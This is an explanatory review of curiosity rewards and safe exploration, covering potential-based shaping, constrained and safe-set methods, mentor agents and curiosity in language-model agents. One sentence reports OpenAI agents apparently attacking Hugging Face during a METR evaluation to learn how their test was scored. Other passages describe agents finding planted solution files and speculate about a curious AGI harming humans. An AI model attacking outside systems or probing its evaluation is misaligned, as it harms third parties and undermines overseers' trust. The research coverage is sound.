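Some people hope that curiosity itself could prevent harm. The forum post *curiosity as a solution to agi alignment* proposes it as an objective for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Curiosity helps children survive and learn the values of the people around them. The post suggests that a curious AI might likewise learn the importance of empathy and cooperation by interacting with humans, and that it might adapt better to new situations than an AI with one fixed goal. But curiosity also leads children to burn themselves, and the post calls for some system of punishment or reward as a safeguard.

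A commenter suggested that an AI that wants to learn as fast as possible should be interested in complex systems that are hard to predict. Living things are more complex than lifeless ones, and intelligent beings are more complex still, so the AI would have a reason to keep humans in existence. But the commenter also warned that the AI might be curious about what happens when it pokes humans, or might realise how interesting they are only after destroying them.

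Other commenters questioned whether living things would be what interested a curious AI most, and pointed out that it might go to extremes to satisfy its curiosity at the expense of everything else. One suggested a limit, such as 1% of the AI's resources per project, but did not know how to define a single project. Another complained that the post leaves out the objective function.

That last complaint is the most serious, because the kind of curiosity affects how much the AI would value humans. If it were rewarded for prediction error, a source of random numbers could reward it as much as a civilisation could. If it were rewarded for information gain, it would value humans only while it had something to learn from them, and it would lose that reason to protect them once the drive ran out. An AI with a narrow question would have no interest in humans unless the question concerned them or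 they got in the way of answering it. The curiosity reward includes no penalty for hurting anyone in any of these cases. The designer has to add that penalty separately, just as the robot's curiosity did not determine the value of C.

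## What does limit the danger of curious exploration?

A curious agent may neglect its task, like the one that kept watching the television in the maze, or it may cause harm while it explores. Researchers have methods for each problem, but a method that stops curiosity from interfering with the task doesn't necessarily prevent harm to the agent or anyone else.

### Curiosity rewards that cancel out

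In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose room A has a potential of 0, room B has a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9. Walking from A to B earns 9, and walking back costs 10. The walk back comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the round trip earns nothing. On any route, the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on arriving there.

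In a task that never ends, only the potential of the starting state is left over. The expected return of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. If the task ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the final potential to zero.

Most curiosity rewards don't fit this formula, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and change as it learns. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with a method that gives the agent its curiosity rewards as usual until the last step of an episode, then takes them all back. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns 4, 2 and 1 in the first three steps of a four-step episode loses 9.07 in the fourth. The loss is more than 7 because later amounts are discounted more. Discounted to the start of the episode,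 the rewards and the loss are both worth 6.61.

Whatever the agent does next, it will later lose the curiosity reward it has already received, along with any it receives from now on. Curiosity therefore gives it no lasting reason to prefer one action to another. The proof assumes that a curiosity reward doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, which is true of both ICM and random network distillation.

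Such a reward can still help, because the agent takes a long time to discover that the reward is worthless and explores in the meantime. But a large loss at the end may teach the agent to avoid the places it reaches late in an episode, which are often where it should explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a second version that first subtracts the average curiosity reward at every step, so the final loss is zero on average.

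The experiment used a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The curiosity reward was larger for positions the agent had visited less often in that episode. The table compares a weak and a strong curiosity reward. The discount factor also differed between the two settings, which made the second one harder.

| Curiosity reward | Weak: training steps | Weak: steps to goal | Strong: training steps | Strong: steps to goal |
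|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never learned | – |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With strong curiosity, the reward with the subtraction was clearly better than the ordinary one. When curiosity was weak, the agent learned more slowly with the subtraction than with the ordinary reward but found a slightly shorter route. Without the subtraction, the agent never learned the task in the harder setting.

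A second test used a grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent with random network distillation never learned to reach the goal, while one whose curiosity rewards were later subtracted found the shortest route, right beside the cliff. On a longer grid, 50 squares wide, no agent learned a stable route, and Forbes and colleagues conclude from the scores that the agents were still falling off on average. Their theorem concerns which policy is best in the end and does not limit how many times the agent falls before finding it.

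### Curiosity that gives way to the task

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, instead adjust the balance between task and curiosity rewards during training. Among policies that earn the maximum possible task reward, they look for the one with the highest sum of both rewards.

Nobody knows in advance how much that is. The method therefore trains two policies, one on both rewards and one on the task reward alone, and uses the second as an estimate of the best. The first policy maximizes

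(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward.

If the curious policy earns less task reward than the other, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and curiosity has more influence.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a map that has a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where red dots appear in new places every episode. The dots distracted an agent that used ordinary random network distillation. With the new method, α fell while the agent explored, for about the first half million steps, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

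They then ran the method on 61 Atari games. Their main measure was the probability that a run would score higher than a run trained on the task reward alone. It was 0.49 for ordinary random network distillation, so curiosity was about as likely to hurt as to help, and 0.65 for the new method. The new method also did better than curiosity that faded on a fixed schedule, probably because games differ in when exploration is useful. In *Carnival*, for example, α fell late in training and the score jumped. The games where ordinary curiosity had already helped showed no clear loss. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with ICM.

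Both methods protect the task reward, so they protect a person or a robot only to the extent that harm lowers that reward. Suppose the robot has finished its work and will get no more task reward, whether or not it survives. Under Chen and colleagues' condition, pulling the lever is acceptable because it doesn't reduce the task reward. The method then ranks the policy with more curiosity reward higher, so the robot pulls the lever. If the other method later subtracts the robot's curiosity rewards, the robot ends up with no reason either to pull the lever or to leave it alone. And if a robot can clean a floor faster by knocking people over, and gets task reward only for the clean floor, both methods preserve a best policy that knocks people over.

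### A separate limit on harm

A designer can keep harm apart from reward altogether. In a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, each step has a cost as well as a reward. A collision might cost 1 and everything else 0. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those with

expected total cost ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the limit d. A penalty for harm can lose out to a sufficiently large curiosity reward, but no amount of curiosity reward makes up for exceeding this limit.

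The limit usually applies to the average cost per episode, which is a problem when the harm is permanent. If destruction has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01, the robot is allowed a 1% risk of destruction in every episode. Over 100 episodes, that compounds to a 63% chance of destruction. To guard against permanent harm, the designer has to base the limit on the total risk over the agent's lifetime.

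The agent also needs to know which policies satisfy the limit before it tries them, because safe exploration means staying within the limit during learning as well as afterward. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms stay within the limit only after they have finished learning.

### Exploring inside a safe set

In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent explores only where a cautious model of the environment predicts an acceptable cost. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every combination of state and action. The standard deviation is small near situations the agent has data on and large far from them. The agent uses these predictions and standard deviations to work out a range of plausible environments. A policy is in the safe set if its expected cost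 stays within the limit d even in the worst of these environments.

Suppose a delivery robot is limited to an average of 0.1 collisions per trip. In the worst plausible environment, it would average 0.05 collisions at a slow speed and 0.14 at a medium speed, so it is only allowed to drive slowly. Its slow trips also provide some information about driving slightly faster. Once the worst-case average for medium speed falls to 0.08, the robot is allowed to drive at that speed too.

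While it explores, the agent's reward is the model's standard deviation, added up over the trip. This is closely related to information gain. For a single measurement with Gaussian noise,

information gain = ½ log₂(1 + model variance / noise variance),

so a measurement is worth half a bit if the two variances are equal and about 1.66 bits if the model's is nine times as large. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for its own sake and maximizes the task reward within the safe set.

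The main theorem of As and colleagues is that, with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that after a finite number of episodes the agent finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it can reach by expanding the safe set step by step. It may never reach a better policy if all the routes to it look too dangerous. The bound on the number of episodes is very loose, since doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by at least 64.

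The proof relies on four main assumptions:

1. The agent knows the cost of every action in every state.
2. The environment behaves smoothly, within known bounds, so that nearby actions have similar results.
3. The noise is Gaussian.
4. The agent starts with at least one policy that is already safe.

In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, the method stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke the limits, as did an earlier exploring agent with no safety constraint. The method's caution lowered its final reward.

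For camera images, As and colleagues tested a version that replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and treats their predictions as the plausible environments. In a standard set of simulated robot tasks, its agents had far fewer violations than those of three other methods, though one of the three earned slightly more reward. In three tasks with sparse rewards, it did much better than an agent without curiosity and broke the limit only once. However, these figures leave out a 200,000-step warm-up in which safety didn't count. The researchers consider a warm-up realistic because a robot might start out under supervision, but something other than the algorithm has to prevent harm then.

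### Later ways to stay safe

An agent can also explore freely as long as it can still fall back on safe behavior. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy, for instance one trained in a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the limit, the agent switches to the cautious policy. With a limit of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 0.5 but not one with an estimate of 0.7.

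The agent plans in its own world model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without hurting anyone, with an added reward for uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that real episodes stay within the limit with high probability. They also bound the total reward the agent loses while learning, which the *ActSafe* theorem doesn't do. They report better safety and performance than other methods in simulation, and also ran the method on a real robot.

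Vignola and colleagues draw possible environments at random from the agent's model and require a policy to be safe in all of them. They also replace the curiosity reward with a minimum amount of information that the agent's planned route must yield. The agent explores only when its route for the task would fall short of that minimum, so the designer doesn't have to weigh curiosity against the task. This method also worked in simulation and on a real robot. The papers on the three methods share some authors, including Yarden As and Andreas Krause, so independent comparisons would strengthen the evidence.

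Two methods come close to information-gap curiosity. The algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) reduces uncertainty only in the regions that matter for doing the task well, which in effect define a narrow question. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent tries the most uncertain option that is probably safe and stops exploring when its greatest remaining uncertainty falls below a set tolerance, which works as a reference point. In both methods, though, a separate constraint provides the safety.

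The simplest protection is a list of permitted actions. *Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule, which someone has to write beforehand, to mark each action as allowed or forbidden in each state. The agent can then explore freely among the allowed actions.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that agents which try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated, propose an agent that leaves exploring to somebody else. The agent, called Mentee, normally takes whatever action it thinks will earn the most reward. Sometimes it hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, and learns from what happens. It does so with probability

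Σ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, κ × V(m, k) / m}.

The sum covers every number of steps m and, for each m, every k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor. This includes information about the environment and the mentor's habits. Looking back k steps makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control long enough to finish something. The weights in square brackets add to 1, and the designer sets κ.

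If κ is 0.1, Mentee hands over control with a probability of about 13% when it has for some time expected to learn 2 bits from the mentor, regardless of how long the mentor stays in control. When it has expected 0.02 bits instead, the probability is 0.13%. Like Inq's probability of exploring, Mentee's probability of handing over control tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

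In the grid experiment, the mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and handed it control in only about 7% of steps.

Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that it is safe when it isn't exploring. It may then wrongly conclude that a dangerous action is a good one and walk into a trap. A mentor who can recognise danger could instead watch the agent and veto risky actions, and the researchers agree that this is better where it works. They argue that Mentee is still useful because people avoid many disasters without being able to recognise them in advance. For example, a pilot may never have considered some complicated series of moves that would crash the plane, and so wouldn't know to veto it.

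### What the robot must know about the lever

Each method keeps the robot from pulling the lever only if it has certain knowledge beforehand. The last column shows which kind of curiosity each method can use.

| Method | Needed for the robot to refuse | Kind of curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid rewards or adjusted balance | Destruction loses task reward, and how likely it is | Either |
| Limit on average cost | Destruction has a cost, and how likely it is | Either |
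| List of permitted actions | The lever is forbidden | Either |
| Safe set | Destruction has a cost, the lever may be live, and some other policy is safe | Either for safety, information for efficient learning |
| Mentor | The mentor leaves the lever alone, and the robot estimates the danger well when acting for itself | Information |

Unlike a limit on average cost, the safe set doesn't require the robot to know that the probability of a live lever is 0.1. As long as a live lever is plausible, the worst case is certain destruction, so the robot doesn't pull it. But if the designer sets the confidence level too low, so that the plausible environments need to include the true one only 80% of the time, the robot could leave out the live lever.

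Vignola and colleagues' method works only if the lever is live in at least one sampled environment. If each sample has a 10% chance of that, ten samples will all miss the danger 35% of the time, and fifty will all miss it 0.5% of the time. Their theorem gives the number of samples needed for a guarantee, but they acknowledge that this number can be large, and they use far fewer in practice. Neural networks of the same design may also all be wrong about the lever.

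In the proof by As and colleagues, every policy in the safe set meets the limit, so a robot rewarded for prediction error would be just as safe inside the set. It might waste its time on the random screen, though, and the set would then stop growing. The method would also still need the model's uncertainty to decide what belongs in the safe set, because the robot only learns its prediction error about the lever after pulling it.

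Mentee needs such a measure for its curiosity too. If it used expected surprisal instead of information gain, it would expect m bits from the random screen over every m steps. With κ at 0.1, it would hand control to the mentor in one step out of ten forever.

A robot that refuses to pull the lever may also never get the key to the locked box. A robot can learn about driving a little faster by driving slowly, but it can't gently test a lever that either destroys it or does nothing. It needs another way to find out, such as looking through a window that shows the wiring. Looking is safe and informative, so a reward for reducing uncertainty would give the robot a reason to do it. If the robot saw that the wires were disconnected, it could pull the lever and open the box.

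## Do language-model agents have either kind of curiosity?

Like the robot at the window, an agent built on a language model can often find things out before it acts, by opening a file, searching the web or asking its user a question. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one. The results of any search or command become part of that text.

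Researchers train many such models with reinforcement learning. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model try the same problem several times and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is the problem of sparse rewards again, and researchers have tried both kinds of curiosity as a remedy.

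### Rewarding a model for surprising itself

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, which stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, reward a model for answers that it considers improbable. For an answer of T tokens,

bonus = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | question, earlier tokens),

where π is the probability the model gave to each token. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a bonus of 2 bits. The model then receives

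r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × bonus),

where r is the reward for a right or wrong answer and the designer sets the other three numbers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1, κ is 2 and α is 0.1. A right answer with a bonus of 3 bits gets 1.3, and one with a bonus of 1 bit gets 1.1. Wrong answers with the same bonuses get −0.7 and −0.9, so the model loses most for being confidently wrong. The bonus can't exceed 0.5, which means that no wrong answer ever becomes worth giving.

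The second bonus is for models trained with a critic, a network that predicts what reward an unfinished answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave the critic up to 16 outputs, trained each on a different random part of the data, and added a bonus for the spread of their predictions. This resembles the earlier method that rewards disagreement among several world models. The average disagreement fell steadily during training and was smaller on the training problems than on unfamiliar ones.

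The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems and tested it on four other problem sets. The perplexity bonus raised its average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. The disagreement bonus raised it from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 outputs, but made almost no difference with two. These gains are small. On each of the two test sets that are 30-problem AIME competitions, the perplexity bonus added less than one correct answer per attempt at the whole set.

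How the perplexity bonus faded mattered as much as the bonus itself:

| Weight on the bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6% |

On average, a bonus that never faded did no better than no bonus. The designer had to end this curiosity on a schedule because nothing guarantees that it will end by itself. The cap limits the perplexity bonus for a single answer, but a model can keep collecting the bonus on answer after answer by choosing unlikely words, just as the agent in the maze could always change the channel on its television.

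Dai and colleagues also found a benefit that the scores don't measure. The model started out more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This difference disappeared under ordinary training but lasted throughout training with the perplexity bonus.

### Rewarding steps towards an answer

The other approach starts from a definite question. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, trained a model that answers questions by searching the web over several turns. After each turn they measured how probable the model now considered the correct answer, and rewarded the change:

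reward for turn t = p(correct answer | everything up to turn t) − p(correct answer | everything up to turn t − 1).

For an answer of several tokens, p is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. The last turn, when the model answers, is instead scored by how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.05 and the next four searches take it to 0.05, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.80. The rewards are 0, 0.25, −0.05 and 0.55. They add up to 0.75, the difference between the last probability and the first, so the total reward from a run's searches can never exceed 1. This holds for the raw rewards, which the method rescales within each group before using them.

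Although this reward is called information gain, it measures the change in the correct answer's probability, not the reduction in entropy defined earlier. Suppose the model gives each of four answers a probability of 25%, and then a misleading web page raises a wrong answer to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each. The model's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, a gain of 1.76 bits. Wang and colleagues' reward is −0.24, because the correct answer's probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01. Their method therefore discourages false certainty, which a reward for lower entropy would encourage.

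They tested it on seven sets of questions with two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. These are the average word-overlap scores out of 100:

| Reward during training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Search turns only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The small model gained 15.3 points from the combination and the larger one 6.8. Wang and colleagues explain that the small model's answers within a group were more often all equally bad, which gave ordinary GRPO no training signal. The rewards for separate turns still differed between its better and worse searches.

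The method needs the correct answer during training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on open-ended questions. The trainer uses that answer to measure the gap, while the model has no estimate of how far it is from answering the question. Once training ends, the model receives no reward for getting closer, but it still tends to search in ways that helped during training.

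Several methods from 2026 vary the idea. *CIGPO* (2026) measures the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't change as the model trains. It also uses the logarithm of the probability, which makes a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 count as much as one from 0.1 to 1. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to decide which unfinished searches to continue.

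A small change to the formula can remove the limit on the total reward. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards rises in the model's belief in the right answer but ignores falls. If that belief is measured as a probability and goes from 0.2 to 0.6, back to 0.2 and up to 0.6 again, the agent is rewarded for a rise of 0.8, though the belief ends only 0.4 higher than it started. The method also has a separate efficiency term, which may outweigh the extra reward from such detours.

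*InfoPO* (2026) calculates a curiosity reward for agents that talk with users by comparing how probable the agent's next action is with the latest feedback and with that feedback hidden. This doesn't require the correct answer. An action earns the reward when the feedback it obtains changes what the agent does next, but feedback can do this without being useful. If a user tossed a coin and the agent repeated the result, the agent would earn an average of 1 bit per toss, which is a form of the noisy-TV problem. *InfoPO* combines the curiosity reward with a reward for completing the task, and gives the task reward less weight when that reward doesn't distinguish between the attempts in a group.

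Of these methods, the one in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) may be the closest to an information gap. It trains a model to ask questions before making a guess, and rewards a question for its expected information gain and for leading to a correct guess within three turns. With four equally likely possibilities, a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly has an expected gain of 1 bit, and one that separates a single possibility from the other three has an expected gain of 0.81 bits.

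### A phone agent that consults the manual

Curiosity can also direct an agent without being part of its training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built an agent that operates smartphone apps and looks up information about an app when it finds the app hard to predict. It works as follows:

1. Before tapping or typing, the model predicts a description of the next screen.
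2. It acts, sees the real screen and describes that.
3. The program compares the probabilities behind the two descriptions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have nothing in common. It adds a little for probability spread over unlikely words.
4. It adds up these scores for each app, weighted by the difficulty of the task and how long ago each step was.
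5. When the total passes a threshold, the system searches documentation, source code and records of past runs, and writes a short guide to the app for the model to use.

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would trigger a search after the third step. The agent uses prediction error to detect missing knowledge, but it then responds as if it had an information gap, by looking for an explanation instead of more surprises. An app full of random advertisements could still trigger a search, but the agent would only consult the manual unnecessarily.

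The researchers tested the agent on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in about twenty apps. The table shows how many tasks it completed with different language models, all from 2025:

| Model | Without guides | With guides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, older agent software | 73 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer agent software | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 103 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 71 | 70 |

The guides helped GPT-5 mostly on the hardest 19 tasks, where it went from 11 successes to 15. On the same tasks, Grok 4 Fast fell from 10 to 6. The comparison shows the effect of the guides, but not whether the curiosity score triggered fetches at the right moments. To test that, the researchers would need an agent that fetched guides at random or had them from the start.

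### Solutions left in plain sight

The phone agent looks things up because its designers programmed it to. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents investigate something useful when nobody has told them to expect it. The researchers placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps such as email and calendars, it was an extra command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

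A solution counted as found if its name or description appeared on the agent's screen, and as used if the agent then issued any command that mentioned it. The three main models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks. Each had ten attempts at every task.

| Test | Model | Found (% of runs) | Used (% of runs) | Used, as % of found |
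|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| | Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| | Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | under 1 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| | Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

On two of the tests, agents nearly always ignored what they found. But on Terminal-Bench, two of the three models used most of the solutions they found, so the paper's title is too broad.

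Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents suspected a trap or thought that using the solution would be cheating. They had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after finding a solution they didn't use. GLM-4.7 found no cases of suspicion, and the agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5% of cases. Usually the reasoning either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it without discussing it further. Written reasoning may leave things out, but this is fair evidence that the agents didn't register the solution as important.

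Agents could use a planted solution when prompted. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of the original tasks and 55.9% with a solution planted. It used the solution in 37% of runs, which rose to 53% when it received a message, on discovering the solution, asking it to reflect on whether anything it had seen was relevant. When the task instructions included finding and running the file, it did so in 95% of runs and completed 82% of the tasks.

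More reasoning also increased the use of planted solutions, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. On SWE-Bench Verified, adding a file-editing tool lowered gpt-oss-120b's use of them from 17.4% to 11.3%, while the model completed more tasks. An agent can therefore get better at its job while paying less attention to the unexpected. But the prompt that made agents most likely to use planted solutions, which told them to investigate every file they discovered, also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench.

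Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often, made almost no difference. Three attempts to train the habit into a model also failed. They used examples of curious opening moves, files that vanished and came back, and misleading turns that the model had to recover from.

An agent with either kind of curiosity should have opened the file, whether because it was surprising or because it raised an obvious question. But the experiments didn't compare models trained with and without a curiosity reward, so they can't show whether such a reward would help. The models were from 2025, and more reasoning made a large difference, so stronger models may well do better.

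Some agents pursue answers that nobody asked for. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to learn how their test was scored. This motive alone doesn't show whether their training rewarded curiosity.

### Sampling or investigating?

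Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity. Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding prediction error in the first place, is one of the authors. When people use a language model, its weights are normally fixed. A higher temperature, several attempts at an answer or a search through documents will change what the model writes, but the function that turns text into probabilities remains the same. The paper calls this stochastic exploration and would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four commitments, with a fifth for open-ended work:

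1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.
5. In open-ended work, the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

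In the paper's example, two agents study a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The other, a curious agent, works out what each rival hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that best separates them, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

By this standard, the perplexity bonus of Dai and colleagues doesn't meet the first commitment, because it concerns the model's own words and not the world's response to them. That seems right, but Amayuelas and colleagues don't discuss Dai and colleagues' other bonus, which is based on disagreement among a critic's outputs. The critic predicts whether an answer is correct, which the model doesn't decide, so this disagreement is closer to uncertainty about the environment.

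Agents that store notes on past failures don't meet the third commitment, since they choose actions to complete the task rather than to improve a prediction. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs to maximise a score, don't meet the fifth, because people supply the problem. The paper's best example of the first four is WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses in plain English, revises them as results come in, and chooses actions using a curiosity reward. Prediction error worked best as that reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

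Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that a model already learns within a task, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context. They accept that this in-context learning can satisfy the first two commitments. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

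This reply holds for an ordinary agent, but not necessarily for a better-designed one. WorldLLM doesn't change its language model's weights either, so a fixed model can be part of a curious system if something around it keeps hypotheses and selects tests.

Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. The paper answers that acting and observing don't amount to learning, and cites the planted-solution experiments in support. Those experiments are only indirect evidence, because they measured whether agents followed up on what they saw, not whether their predictions improved.

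The last objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that it does so at the wrong time, because after training an agent can't revise its weights in response to what it has just seen. The game-playing agents of Burda and colleagues also learned only during training, but that was when they explored, whereas people mostly use language models after training has stopped.

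The paper's main claim also goes further than its own rules allow. Where the relevant computation might be hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues hold that one should conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". A large language model is such a network, and training with a reward for informative questions might teach it to predict and compare outcomes internally. The paper proposes four tests for cases like this:

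- The agent predicts the result of an action beforehand, and the experimenter scores the prediction.
- After a set of observations, its predictions of other results improve more than those of an agent that didn't get the observations.
- Between two actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and it loses this preference when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal.
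- Its predictions stay accurate after a reset that clears the context but keeps its stored memory, and get worse after one that clears both.

The third test would be easy to set up for the robot with the lever. An experimenter could offer it two windows that take the same time to look through, one facing the wiring and the other a blank wall, and see whether it prefers the view of the wiring.

The fifth commitment would change what an agent wants to find out, as well as its research skills. When a user supplies the question, the agent has one information gap to close, so its curiosity can end and a designer can foresee some of what it will want to know. An agent that picks its own questions may never run out of them, and it could choose some that are dangerous to investigate. Amayuelas and colleagues present this kind of curiosity as a goal for the field, and add that it will have to stay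 aligned with human interests.
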